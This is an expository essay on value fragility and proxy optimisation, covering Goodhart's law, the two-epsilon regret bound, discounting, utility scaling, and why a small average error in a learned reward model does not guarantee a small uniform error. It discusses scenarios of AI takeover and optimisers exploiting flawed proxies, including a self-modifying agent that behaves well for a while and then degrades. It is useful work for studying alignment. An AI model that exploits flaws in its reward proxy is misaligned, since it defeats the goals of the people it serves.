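# Does a nearly correct utility function lead to a nearly best outcome? Uniform approximation bounds and the fragility of value

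## What is the disagreement about?

A utility function gives every possible state of the world a number, with higher numbers for better states. Economists and philosophers use such functions to describe rational choice, and writers on artificial intelligence use them to describe what a very capable machine might try to bring about. Nobody can write down a function that captures everything people care about, so anyone who needs one has to use a substitute. The disagreement is about what happens when a very powerful agent maximises a substitute that is nearly right. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in 2009 that the result could be a future worth almost nothing. This seems to conflict with a theorem, provable in one line, that maximising a function that is nearly right about every state leads to a nearly best state. Either one of the two claims is wrong, or "nearly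 right" means something different in each.

### States, utilities and proxies

The philosopher Sven Neth gives a simple example in *Against Proxy Optimization*. Suppose only happiness and beauty matter, and a state of the world is a pair ⟨x, y⟩ giving the amount of each. The true utility, u, is x + y. Resources are finite, so the only reachable states are those where 2^x + 2^y is at most 20 and neither x nor y is negative. The best of these has about 3.32 of each, for a true utility of about 6.64.

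But beauty is hard to measure, so a planner might maximise happiness alone. The function the planner maximises is called the proxy, written û, and here û is x. The planner ends up at ⟨4.25, 0⟩, with a lot of happiness, no beauty and a true utility of 4.25. The loss, which technical papers call regret, is the shortfall in true utility from the best reachable state, here about 2.4. Whether the planner has done any harm depends on the starting point, since the move lowers true utility from 6 if it starts at ⟨3, 3⟩ but raises it slightly from 4 if it starts at ⟨2, 2⟩.

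Actions rarely have certain outcomes, so an expected-utility maximiser weights the utility of each possible state by its probability and takes the action with the highest total. An even gamble between ⟨3, 3⟩ and ⟨2, 2⟩ has an expected utility of 5, so anyone maximising u prefers it to a guaranteed ⟨4.25, 0⟩. The planner prefers the guaranteed state, because its happiness is 4.25 and the gamble's expected happiness is only 2.5.

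A proxy can leave out something that matters, give the right things the wrong weights, or track something that merely tends to accompany what matters, as test scores do for education, step counts for health and GDP for welfare. Utility also has no natural unit, so whether an error is large depends on the gap in utility between the best and worst reachable states. An error of 1 is trivial if that gap is 1,000 but can be ruinous if it is 2.

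### The claim that value is fragile

Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile*, published on 29 January 2009, argues that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals reliably and in detail, along with the standards by which people revise their morals. Yudkowsky fears that the future will be dull, but is content for it to be unfamiliar. He thinks success would look something like a galactic civilisation of beings whose lives nobody now alive could understand.

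Yudkowsky argues that leaving out one part of human value could make the whole future worthless. A mind with almost all of human value but without boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over, might find one superb experience and replay it until the end of time. A mind that knew exactly which feelings people enjoy, but not that the feelings ought to be about anything, would have the thrill of discovery without discovering anything. A third mind would make real discoveries but have no consciousness with which to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky admits he doesn't know whether such a mind is possible. "A single blow and all value shatters," he writes, though he adds that several different omissions would do this, but not every omission would.

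Yudkowsky doesn't expect a superintelligence to notice that the endless replay is pointless, because he considers human boredom a quirk of human evolution. He argues that most possible maximisers would explore for as long as exploring helped, then repeat the best option they had found, and nothing in their goals would give them a reason to restore the missing value. He says the full defence rests on about three quarters of the posts he had written for the blog *Overcoming Bias*. The essay itself gives the conclusion and some vivid examples, but no measure of how far a set of goals can stray before the future loses its worth. Much of the later argument arises from that omission.

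Fifteen years later, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave the idea a more general form in *Value fragility and AI takeover* (2024). In this version, if two sets of values differ slightly, optimising hard enough for each will usually produce futures that differ in ways that matter. This applies to any two agents, whether or not either has human values. If A's values differ a little from B's, a future that A has optimised very hard should look poor to B, and usually vice versa.

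Carlsmith is unsure whether Yudkowsky's original claim needs the word "extreme", but keeps it because slight differences in values may have little effect under milder effort. Human values and a passion for paperclips, the stock example of an alien goal, lead to different choices even under quite mild effort, but they are not slightly different values. An AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest, with a somewhat skewed idea of each, may well act much as it would with the right ideas when choosing among ordinary options. It presumably takes a hard search through unusual options to make its choices differ substantially.

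The claim also has exceptions. Someone who mainly wants the universe to be free of suffering has little to fear from a universe of paperclips. If A gives some weight to what B values, A's ideal future will probably contain something B values. The claim is therefore about what to expect by default, and Carlsmith asks for a more rigorous account of when and why it should be true. Arguments about AI still rely heavily on it. A superintelligence could have any goal, but this does not show that its builders will miss a good one, just as the fact that guns can point anywhere does not show that people cannot aim them. The missing step is the fragility claim that the good targets are very small.

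### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the usual explanation of why small errors should grow so large. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article by Yudkowsky, gives both the original and the popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Suppose a regulator requires banks to hold precisely defined reserves of 3 per cent. Accountants soon arrange the balance sheets to fit the definition, and the figure becomes a much worse guide to whether a bank is sound.

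*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that share the name Goodhart's law. In the regressional kind, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so picking the highest score partly selects for noise that happened to raise the score. In the causal kind, an intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal, as when a teacher raises grades by changing them. In the adversarial kind, other agents manipulate the measure for their own ends.

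Extremal Goodhart is the kind most directly relevant to fragility. A proxy tracks the goal well over ordinary states, but selecting for high scores leads to extreme states where that relationship no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. The proxy may be too simple. For example, a low-degree polynomial can fit the observed range because the higher-order terms are tiny there, but those terms dominate further out. Alternatively, the world or the measuring instrument may work differently beyond some boundary. A wind gauge that reads correctly up to its design limit and too low above it will stop tracking wind damage in the storms that do the most damage. Carlsmith takes the idea to its limit, where a world that is optimal for B should be worth about as much to A as a random universe. This is a strong step because it assumes that hard optimisation leaves none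 of the original agreement between their values.

*Goodhart's Curse* adds that a maximiser tends to choose states that the proxy scores above their true utility. Suppose five actions are each worth 10, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 2. Five other actions are each worth −20, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 100. Every estimate is right on average, yet one of the bad actions has the highest estimate about 90% of the time.

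It is unclear how general the curse is. Yudkowsky concedes in the same article that nobody has convincingly stated the exact conditions for it, and he gives a case where it does little damage. If the goal and the proxy are jointly normal and positively correlated, choosing the option with the highest proxy value is still the best way to get a high value of the goal.

### How the bound entered the debate

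Let epsilon be the uniform error, the largest gap between the proxy and the true utility over all states considered. The state that maximises the proxy has a true utility at most two epsilon below the best available, because the proxy can be at most epsilon too high at that state and at most epsilon too low at the best one. In Neth's example, the proxy ignores beauty, which can reach 4.25, so epsilon is 4.25 and the bound allows a loss of 8.5. This exceeds the difference in true utility between the best and worst reachable states, so the bound rules out none of them. If epsilon were 0.01, the loss could be at most 0.02.

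The alignment researcher Alex Turner brought up the bound in a review of *But exactly how complex and fragile?*, an essay in which Katja Grace doubted that small errors in values must mean losing everything. Turner was writing about Markov decision processes, models in which an agent acts in a series of steps and collects a reward at each. Perfectly optimising a reward function with error epsilon can lose up to two epsilon per time step, which adds up over a long future. Turner did not find this reassuring, and cited it along with *Goodhart's Curse* to support the view that no course of action serves every goal at once, so something has to steer towards the good ones.

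John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, put the bound to more hopeful use in a comment on *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, a post announcing a paper of the same name by Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024). The paper treats reward functions as vectors, counts two of them as close when the angle between them is small, and uses that angle to work out how far an agent can optimise a proxy before the true reward starts to fall. Wentworth objected to starting from closeness at all. His slogan was that Goodhart is about generalisation, not approximation, and he argued for it from the two-epsilon bound. If a proxy is close to the truth everywhere, maximising it does little harm, so if maximising it does great harm, the proxy must be far from the truth somewhere.

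Wentworth's examples were the British reward for dead snakes, which led people to farm snakes, and the Soviet factories that met their targets for the number of nails by making tiny, useless ones. Manheim and Garrabrant, who tell the cobra version of the snake story, call it a supposed event, but the argument holds even if it never happened. Once people farm snakes, the number of dead snakes is not even a rough measure of what the officials wanted.

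One of the paper's authors replied under the post that the two sides were measuring the distance between goals differently. The paper's measure weights all states and actions equally. People who call two goals close usually mean that the goals agree in the situations that normally come up, and optimisation then leads away from those situations. Another commenter, who had proved theorems about power-seeking in the same kind of model, called the best known bounds on the loss from an approximate reward "horrible".

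Wentworth made the point again in response to Carlsmith's essay, saying the essay had missed something important. Asked what difference it made, Wentworth answered that the discussion of AI takeover mostly stands, with mild changes to the arguments. The larger change was to the discussion of whether agents could defuse the conflict by being nice to one another, since agents A and B may disagree about what would count as satisfying A's values in circumstances far from any they know. So Wentworth did not offer the bound as a refutation of fragility. The bound implies that the danger comes from large errors in some situations rather than small errors in all of them.

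Even so, the slogan claims more than the theorem proves. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a written dialogue that discusses the slogan, one speaker recalls deciding at twenty to maximise pages read per day, and drifting towards light, quick books as a result. Easy books are not an exotic edge case, so this doesn't look like a failure to generalise. That is a fair objection to the slogan, but it doesn't affect the theorem. Page counts had overrated easy books from the start, so the uniform error was large, even though it occurred among familiar states. The speaker goes on to accept a more careful version, that an approximate idea of the good is probably fine but one that is wildly wrong in some region is a serious problem.

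The other speaker's condition, that the proxy be approximately correct everywhere, is stricter than necessary. A large error does little harm in a state that both the proxy and the true utility rank very low, because a maximiser is unlikely to go there. A comment on the dialogue adds theorems showing that if errors are independent of true utility and rarely extreme, selecting harder on the proxy keeps increasing true utility.

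The wider dispute continues in Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, which criticises a central argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. How much the bound matters to this dispute depends on two questions. The first is whether anyone can obtain a proxy that is accurate everywhere a powerful optimiser might go, when the evidence behind the proxy comes from ordinary life. The second is whether the fragility claim ever contradicted the theorem. It may not have, because the theorem assumes that the proxy is close to the true utility everywhere, and a mind without boredom ranks the endless replay at the top while the true utility ranks it near the bottom.

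## Why does a proxy within epsilon everywhere lose at most two epsilon?

The proof involves only two states: the best reachable state, b, and the state the optimiser chooses, c. It goes as follows, with ε standing for epsilon.

- The proxy scores c at most ε too high, so u(c) ≥ û(c) − ε.
- The optimiser chose c, so no reachable state has a higher proxy score, and û(c) ≥ û(b).
- The proxy scores b at most ε too low, so û(b) ≥ u(b) − ε.

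Combining these lines gives u(c) ≥ û(c) − ε ≥ û(b) − ε ≥ u(b) − 2ε, so the loss, u(b) − u(c), is at most 2ε. This bound holds regardless of how many states there are, where the proxy came from or whether its errors follow a pattern. It holds even if an adversary places the errors where they do the most harm.

No smaller multiple of ε would work as a bound. Suppose two states have true utilities of 0.90 and 0.70, and the proxy scores both at 0.80. The proxy is 0.10 too low for the first and 0.10 too high for the second, so ε is 0.10. If the optimiser breaks the tie in favour of the second state, it loses 0.20, which is exactly 2ε. The loss can be nearly 2ε even without a tie. If the proxy scores the second state at 0.801, the optimiser strictly prefers it and still loses 0.20, while 2ε rises only to 0.202.

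Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, give a similar example and then consider random errors. One option is worth 1 and the other 1 − 2ε. A separate coin toss for each option decides whether the proxy scores it ε too high or ε too low, and no score can exceed 1. One time in four, the better option gets the low score and the worse option gets the high one, so they tie. An agent that chooses the worse option in a tie then loses 2ε, so its average loss is ε/2, a quarter of the loss from the worst possible errors.

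### Which errors matter

The proof discards some information by replacing both errors with ε. Keeping them gives an exact equation:

u(b) − u(c) = [u(b) − û(b)] + [û(c) − u(c)] − [û(c) − û(b)].

The first bracket is the proxy's underestimate of b, and the second is its overestimate of c. The last bracket is the amount by which c's proxy score exceeds b's, which can't be negative because the optimiser chose c. The loss is therefore at most the underestimate of b plus the overestimate of c. The argument works for any benchmark b among the options, such as leaving things as they are, and not just for the best state.

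This form can be much tighter. For Neth's planner, who maximises happiness alone, the two-epsilon bound allowed a loss of 8.5. The sharper form limits the loss to 3.32, because the proxy omits 3.32 units of beauty at the best state and correctly scores the chosen state, which has no beauty. The proxy scores the chosen state 0.93 higher than the best state, and subtracting this margin from 3.32 gives the actual loss of about 2.4.

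The sharper form also excludes errors that can't affect a choice. If a proxy rates every state 0.30 too high, its uniform error is 0.30, so the simple bound allows a loss of up to 0.60. In the sharper form, the overestimate of 0.30 at c and the underestimate of −0.30 at b add to zero, so there is no loss.

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a version of this bound for any set of options. They study agents that must use a fixed set of past records to choose a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. Their bound has two parts. The first is small if at least one good option is not badly underestimated, and the second is the largest overestimate of any option. Keeping the first part small can be easy, since records of an expert at work will usually show that the expert's policy is good. The second is much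 harder to keep small because that requires knowing something about every policy, including the many that nobody has tried.

Overestimates are therefore more dangerous than underestimates. An optimiser choosing among a million options may do very well if the proxy scores one excellent option correctly and underrates the rest. But it will pick a worthless option if the proxy scores that option highest, even if every other score is correct. Buckman and colleagues use this asymmetry to argue for deliberately pessimistic scores.

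### Lotteries, restricted options and weaker optimisers

The bound also holds when outcomes are uncertain. If the proxy is within ε of the true utility at every state, then its error on any lottery over states is an average of errors between −ε and ε. The expected proxy score is therefore within ε of the expected true utility. The original proof then applies with lotteries in place of states, so an agent that maximises the expected proxy score loses at most 2ε of expected true utility.

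This bound assumes that the agent has the right probabilities. Errors in the probabilities, such as those from estimating them with samples, are a further source of loss. *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2025) analyzes a program that compares each candidate text with sampled reference texts and picks the one with the highest average utility. With high probability, the loss is at most the sum of three terms. Two shrink as the samples and the training data grow. The third comes from error in the utility function, has the same factor of two, and doesn't depend on the number of samples or the amount of training data.

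The bound also holds when laws, budgets or physics restrict the options, because the proof refers only to states the optimiser can bring about. ε therefore has to bound the proxy's error only on those states, however wrong the proxy is about the rest. Restriction may still increase the actual loss. Suppose three states have true utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0.5, and the proxy scores them 1, 0.5 and 0.6. With all three available, the optimiser picks the best one and loses nothing. If the first becomes unavailable, it picks the worst and loses 0.1. The uniform error is 0.1, so both losses are within the bound of 0.2.

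An optimiser may also fail to find the highest proxy score. If it can fall short by up to δ, the second line of the proof becomes û(c) ≥ û(b) − δ, and the loss is at most 2ε + δ. This version is also useful when there is no highest score. For example, if the possible scores are all the numbers below 1, none is the highest, but an optimiser can get within any positive δ of 1.

### Long sequences of choices

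Many models of agents score a future by adding up the rewards at each step. They often discount later rewards by a factor γ for each step of delay, so the weights are 1, γ, γ² and so on, which add up to 1/(1 − γ). If the proxy reward is within ε of the true reward at every step, the proxy's total for any policy is within ε/(1 − γ) of the true total. The usual argument then limits the loss to 2ε/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.99, the weights add up to 100 and the loss can reach 200ε. Tětek and colleagues show that this bound is also tight, because an agent can face the same tie at every step and break it badly each time.

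If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the total can be as high as 100, so a loss of 200ε is the same share of the possible total as a loss of 2ε in a single choice. With a per-step error of 0.01, the loss can reach 2 out of a possible 100. The same reasoning applies to Turner's remark that the loss is up to two epsilon per time step. Over a thousand undiscounted steps, the loss can reach 2,000ε, but the possible total also grows to 1,000.

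The reassurance fails when most of the value comes from rare events. Suppose one policy earns a reward of 1 at the first step and nothing afterwards, while another never earns anything. Let the proxy underrate the first policy by 0.006 at every step and overrate the second by the same amount. With γ at 0.99, these errors add up to 0.6 over the whole future, so the proxy gives the good policy a total of 0.4 and the worthless one a total of 0.6. The optimiser picks the worthless policy and loses the entire reward of 1, even though the proxy is wrong by only 0.006 at each step. Detecting this danger requires measuring the error over whole futures and comparing it with the differences in value between them.

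Small errors about probabilities can do far more harm than small errors about rewards. In another example from Tětek and colleagues, an agent earns 1 at each step as long as every observation so far has been good. One action always leads to a good observation, and the other does so 98% of the time. The agent believes the chance is 99% for both, so each estimate is off by 0.01. If it breaks the tie by always choosing the second action and γ is 0.99, it collects about 33 out of a possible 100. An error of 0.01 in the reward could have lowered its total by at most 2.

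Tětek and colleagues also find an exception to the rule of adding δ for an imperfect optimiser. The agent's own shortfall adds to the losses from its mistaken utility and beliefs as long as the agent can't rewrite itself. If it can, a small initial shortfall may be followed by a disaster later. Discounting makes distant losses look small from the start, so the agent can choose a plan in which it behaves well for a while and then takes a worthless action forever. If γ is 0.99 and the plan loses at most 1 out of 100 when judged from the first step, then by about the 460th step the agent may be losing everything it could still have earned.

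This deterioration comes from imperfect optimisation. A perfect optimiser with a slightly wrong reward function would never rewrite itself into an agent that does worse by that function, so its bound remains 2ε/(1 − γ) at every step. These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect agent would decline this way. But anyone who cares about the distant future as much as the present, and discounts only to make the calculations easier, has reason to worry about these worst cases.

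### What is epsilon measured in?

Utility has no natural unit because, in the standard theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, a utility function only represents someone's choices among lotteries. Multiplying the function by a positive number or adding a constant to it leaves those choices unchanged. A claim that a proxy is "within 0.01" therefore means nothing until someone fixes the scale.

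Without a common scale, the uniform error can be large for a good proxy or small for a bad one. A proxy equal to 1,000 times u leads to the same choices as u, but its scores can be very far from u. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this point about reward functions, where multiplying by a positive constant preserves the ranking of policies but can make the distance arbitrarily large. Conversely, if the unit is so large that all utilities lie between 0 and 0.001, a proxy with scores in the same range has an error of at most 0.001, even if it ranks every state backwards.

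The natural remedy is to rescale utility so that the worst reachable state has a utility of 0 and the best has 1. A proxy that scores every state at 0.5 then has a uniform error of at most 0.5, although it contains no information. The 2ε bound allows this proxy a loss of 1, the whole range, so an ε of 0.5 or more guarantees nothing. An ε of 0.05 guarantees that the state the proxy picks has a utility of at least 0.90.

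Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, use two such scales. In their model with finitely many states, 0 is the worst imaginable outcome and 1 is the best, whether or not any state reaches either. In their continuous model, both the true utility and the proxy must reach 0 and 1. The difference matters because the imaginable extremes can lie far beyond the reachable ones. If all the reachable states fall between 0.50 and 0.52 on the first scale, maximizing a proxy with an error of 0.01 can select the worst of them.

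Even scaling utility by the worst and best reachable outcomes can be misleading. Suppose a future of endless torture is worth −999, an empty universe 0 and the best future 1. After rescaling to run from 0 to 1, torture is worth 0, the empty universe 0.999 and the best future 1. Optimizing a proxy with an error of only 0.0005 could then lead to the empty universe instead of the best future, because that error is small only relative to a range that includes torture.

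An unbounded utility cannot be rescaled to fit between 0 and 1. If a proxy is within a finite ε of such a utility everywhere, then raising the proxy score without limit also raises true utility without limit, but few imperfect proxies meet this condition. If the true utility is x + y and the proxy is x + 1.01y, for example, the error is 0.01y, which grows without limit as y grows. The loss may also be undefined, because there is no finite best value to subtract from.

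Lotteries make matters worse, because an unbounded utility can have an infinite expected value. Cross and colleagues describe an optimiser that puts nearly all the probability on worthless states and a tiny probability on ever more valuable ones, so the expected value keeps rising while the likely outcome stays worthless. Philosophers disagree about whether a reasonable agent should accept such gambles. Tětek and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. They note that rewards may grow over time if discounting outweighs the growth, and they exclude cases in which the total could become infinite.

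### Where does catastrophe lie on the scale?

A large loss is not necessarily a catastrophe, because an agent that achieves half the value of the best possible future may still leave everyone far better off than they are now. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, therefore object to measuring performance only against the best case. Measuring it against the worst case doesn't help much either, because a malicious agent would produce that outcome, whereas the usual fear about AI is that a system will ruin what people value as a side effect of pursuing some other goal.

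They propose two other reference points. The baseline value is the expected value of the future if nobody deploys the agent. Any outcome below it is harmful, but the harm may be as minor as a robot knocking over a vase, so the definition needs a second point to measure severity. This is the orthogonal value, the expected value of a course of events that is unrelated to what people want and as simple as possible to describe. One course of events is simpler than another if a shorter computer program can generate its probabilities. An outcome is "η-catastrophic" if its value is at least a fraction η of the way down from the baseline value to the orthogonal value.

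Marklund and colleagues use Minecraft, a game about building with blocks, to illustrate how bad the orthogonal value is. They imagine a world of a billion cells in which a person has spent a long time building a city. A very short program can fill every cell with a random block or air, but a program that produces a beautiful city must be much longer because it has to describe the parks and buildings. The simplest worlds therefore have no city. They are also very unlikely to contain what this person hates most, a city in which every building looks like a giant spider. The orthogonal value is therefore far below the baseline value but far above the worst case.

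This definition comes close to what writers on fragility seem to have in mind, because neither Yudkowsky's nearly worthless future nor Carlsmith's random universe has to be the worst possible one. But it makes sense only if the baseline value is higher than the orthogonal value, and one could invent a strange programming language in which a splendid city has the shortest description.

Marklund and colleagues calculate the baseline and orthogonal values for an artificial world, a 48-by-48 grid whose edges wrap around. Reward is highest near one secret square and lowest near another, and always lies between −1 and 1. Past human effort has already brought the state fairly close to the good square, and without the agent the state would tend to drift closer. With γ at 0.9, the baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the favourable starting position and 3.7 from further improvement.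 The orthogonal value is 0, because a path unrelated to either square is as likely to end up near one as near the other.

The two-epsilon bound shows how accurate a proxy must be for the bound to rule out a catastrophe in this world. With γ at 0.9, the loss is at most 20ε. A perfect agent can do at least as well as the baseline of 7.8, since it can make the same moves. If the proxy reward is within 0.39 of the true reward on every square, the loss is at most 7.8, so the agent's expected total can't fall below the orthogonal value of 0. An error of at most 0.195 on every square keeps the expected total at least halfway from the orthogonal value to the baseline.

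An agent is sure to do at least as well as the baseline if its greatest possible loss, two epsilon, is no larger than the gap between the best possible future and the baseline. Suppose the orthogonal value is 0, the baseline is 0.10 and the best possible future is 1. Any uniform error up to 0.45 then guarantees that the agent does at least as well as the baseline, and an error of 0.10 guarantees at least 0.80, eight times the baseline. Even a fairly rough proxy would therefore be safe, provided its error stayed within 0.45 everywhere.

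### What a catastrophe implies about the proxy

The same inequality also gives a lower bound on the proxy's error when the outcome is bad. Suppose the best reachable state is worth 1, and an optimiser chooses a state worth 0.05. The loss is 0.95, so the overestimate at the chosen state and the underestimate at the best state must add up to at least 0.95, and at least one of them must be 0.475 or more. If the chosen state is the endless replay of a single superb experience, the proxy is wrong by at least nearly half the scale about either the replay or the best future. It may still be right about most of what people value, but it can't be within 0.1 of the true utility everywhere.

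A single wrong score can cause a large loss. Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction where an AI controls the switches for two trains. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last setting causes a crash. The AI has the first three values exactly right but scores the crash at 1.0, so it chooses the crash, for a loss of 0.9. By the inequality, a loss that large requires an error of at least 0.45 at either the best setting or the crash, and the error at the crash is 1.0. The AI is right about three of the four settings, which shows why a low average error doesn't offer the same protection.

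A nondecreasing rescaling of the proxy can't remove the large error. Such a rescaling replaces each score with another number and never gives a higher score a smaller replacement than a lower one. The chosen state therefore still scores at least as high as the best state. The proof uses no other fact about the proxy's scores, so the bound still applies. In the example with a loss of 0.95, no such rescaling can bring both errors below 0.475.

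### Is uniform accuracy necessary?

Uniform accuracy is sufficient for a small loss, and it is also necessary, up to a rescaling of the proxy, if the loss must be small for every pair of states. Suppose an agent that uses the proxy to choose between any two states loses at most δ, even if it breaks ties in favor of the worse state. Then some nondecreasing rescaling of the proxy is within δ/2 of the true utility at every state.

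To construct g, take any proxy score t and all the states that score t or less. Let g(t) be the smallest number that none of their true utilities exceeds, which is the highest of those utilities if there is a highest. Raising t can only add states to the set, so g never decreases.

Take any state a, and let t be its proxy score. The set includes a itself, so g(t) is at least u(a). Every other state in the set has a proxy score no higher than a's, so the agent could choose a over it. By assumption, that choice loses at most δ, so no state in the set is worth more than u(a) + δ. Hence u(a) ≤ g(t) ≤ u(a) + δ, so g(t) − δ/2 is within δ/2 of u(a). Since a could be any state, this completes the proof.

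For example, three states might have proxy scores of 1, 2 and 3 and true utilities of 4, 1 and 3. The largest loss comes from choosing by proxy score between the first two, which gives a state worth 1 instead of one worth 4. So δ is 3, and the construction subtracts 1.5 from g.

| Proxy score | True utility | g | Rescaled score | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
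| 3 | 3 | 4 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

No rescaling can reduce the uniform error below δ/2. If the error were below 1.5, the two-epsilon bound would limit every loss to less than 3, but the choice between the first two states loses exactly 3. Statisticians know this result from isotonic regression, which fits data with values that never decrease. When all data points have equal weight, the smallest possible maximum error is half the largest gap between two values in the wrong order. Stout (2015) uses the same three numbers in *L infinity Isotonic Regression for Linear, Multidimensional, and Tree Orders*, and the best fits are 2.5, 2.5 and anything from 2.5 to 4.5.

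The worst loss over all pairs is therefore exactly twice the smallest uniform error that any nondecreasing rescaling can achieve. Larger sets of options don't increase the worst loss, because an agent that chooses c from a thousand states when b is best could make the same mistake with only b and c available.

*STARC* (2023) proves a related result for reward functions. It introduces distances between them, called STARC metrics, that are small if and only if the worst-case loss is small. The worst case is again taken over pairs, here every move from one policy to another that scores higher under the proxy reward. Any other distance that bounds this loss from above and below equals the STARC metrics to within constant factors.

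The rescaling in the converse preserves choices between guaranteed outcomes, but it may change choices between lotteries. Suppose three states have true utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the proxy scores them 0, 0.1 and 1. The proxy ranks them correctly, so an agent using it loses nothing when choosing between states, and a rescaling can make it match the true utility exactly. Suppose the agent must now choose between the middle state and a gamble with a 20% chance of the best state and an 80% chance of the worst. The original proxy gives the gamble an expected score of 0.2 and the middle state a score of 0.1, so the agent gambles, giving up a certain true utility of 0.5 for an expected 0.2. A guarantee about lotteries therefore requires testing the proxy on pairs of lotteries as well as pairs of states.

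The converse also depends on the words "every pair". A real optimiser chooses from one particular set of reachable states, and a proxy can rank most of that set very badly and still put the best state at the top. If we knew exactly which states the optimiser could reach, the proxy would need to be right about much less, but a guarantee for any set of options requires a proxy whose ranking fits the true utility closely everywhere.

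## Why is accuracy on familiar states not enough?

The two-epsilon bound requires a limit on the proxy's error at every reachable state, and learning rarely provides one. A learning algorithm fits a proxy to a sample of states, and the usual theorems limit its average error, the expected gap between proxy and true utility on new states from the same distribution. That average can be tiny even when a few states have huge errors. A maximiser chooses the state with the highest proxy score, which may be one of those few.

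Suppose an optimiser chooses among a million options with true utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, and the data cover all of them equally. The best option has a utility of 0.99. The proxy is exactly right about 999,999 options but gives a score of 1 to an option whose true utility is 0. Its average error is only 0.000001, but the optimiser picks the worthless option and loses 0.99 compared with the best choice.

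With a million options, the average error must be below 0.0000001 to guarantee a loss below 0.1. The loss is at most the sum of the errors at the best option and the chosen one, and that sum can't exceed the total error, which is a million times the average. An average of exactly 0.0000001 is too high because one option could have an error of 0.1, enough to make an option worth 0.89 appear tied with the best.

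Uneven data make the requirement stricter. If an option makes up only a billionth of the data, its error gets a weight of only a billionth in the average. The limit on the loss is the average error divided by the probability of the rarest option. Random checks won't reliably find the bad option either. Even if a million options are equally likely to be checked, a million random checks have a 37% chance of missing the bad one, and it takes about three million to reduce that chance to 5%.

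A maximiser can find such mistakes even if nobody planted them. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) studied what happens when people choose the option with the highest estimated value. The online article *Optimizer's curse* quotes their simplest example, in which three options are all worth zero. Each estimate is right on average, with a standard deviation of 1, but the highest of the three is on average 0.85 too high. With a million such options, the highest estimate would be about 4.9 too high on average.

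The choice loses no value in this example because every option is worth the same. It loses value when bad options have the noisiest estimates. *Goodhart's Curse* adds that a more powerful agent in effect searches a larger space of options, so it can find smaller flaws in the proxy.

The gap between average and uniform error also appears in ordinary training. *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable* (Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2022) describes a neural network trained to copy a wavy function of one variable, using 1,000 random points between 0 and 1. The average error was 0.0028 and the largest was 0.19, nearly 70 times as big. Even the largest error is modest. The function's values span about 3, so the error is about 6% of that range, and maximising the network's output would lose at most about 12% of it. But with one variable and 1,000 points, almost every part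 of the interval is close to a training example. Such dense coverage is much harder to achieve for states that differ in many ways.

### From average error to uniform error

A small average error implies a small uniform error if the error can't change abruptly between similar states. Let K be the most the error can change per unit of distance. If the error is M at some state, it is at least M/2 at every state within a distance of M/(2K). All of those states add to the average, so a large error anywhere raises it, provided the data cover the states nearby.

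How much it forces up the average depends on the number of dimensions, m, in which states can differ. The size of the neighbourhood is proportional to (M/K)^m, which shrinks very fast as m grows. Let A be the root-mean-square error, a kind of average that gives large errors extra weight. Up to a constant factor, the argument gives

M ≤ A^(2/(m+2)) × K^(m/(m+2)).

*Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (2018) proves an inequality of this form for small errors. *Convergence of kernel and neural-network methods for Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equations on unbounded domains* (2026) gives a version that also covers rougher functions but has a worse exponent.

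Suppose K is 1 and we want a uniform error of at most 0.1. Ignoring the constant, which only makes the requirement stricter, the root-mean-square error has to be about 0.01 in two dimensions, 0.00001 in eight, and 10^−50 in 98. A description of the world has far more than 98 dimensions, so this conversion gives very little reassurance unless most of those dimensions don't matter.

The limit K must also apply to the true utility, because the error is the difference between the two functions. But the true utility may change sharply. In Cross and colleagues' railway junction, moving one switch can turn a setting worth 0.7 into a crash worth 0.

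In general, a better learning algorithm can't solve this problem. Berner and colleagues consider a learner trying to approximate an unknown neural network. The learner knows the network's size and can get its exact output at any point. They prove that the number of points needed for high uniform accuracy grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For a network with 15 inputs, seven layers of up to 45 units and coefficients of at most 2, the learner needs more than 10^160 points to reach a uniform error of 1/1024. The number needed for a small root-mean-square error grows only polynomially with the number of inputs.

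That example is more extreme than it looks, because the outputs of such networks can run into the trillions, and an error of 1/1024 is minute compared with that range. Berner and colleagues also point out that uniform accuracy is achievable for some other kinds of function. For instance, values at 1,000 different points are enough to determine exactly any polynomial in one variable of degree less than 1,000. A learner with enough information about the structure of the true utility might therefore do much better, but that information has to come from somewhere other than the sample.

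### When are data safe to learn from?

These difficulties matter for AI because developers often infer the goal from data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer. The chatbot then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a proxy, and its training data come from some distribution over state-action pairs, which for a chatbot are prompt-answer pairs.

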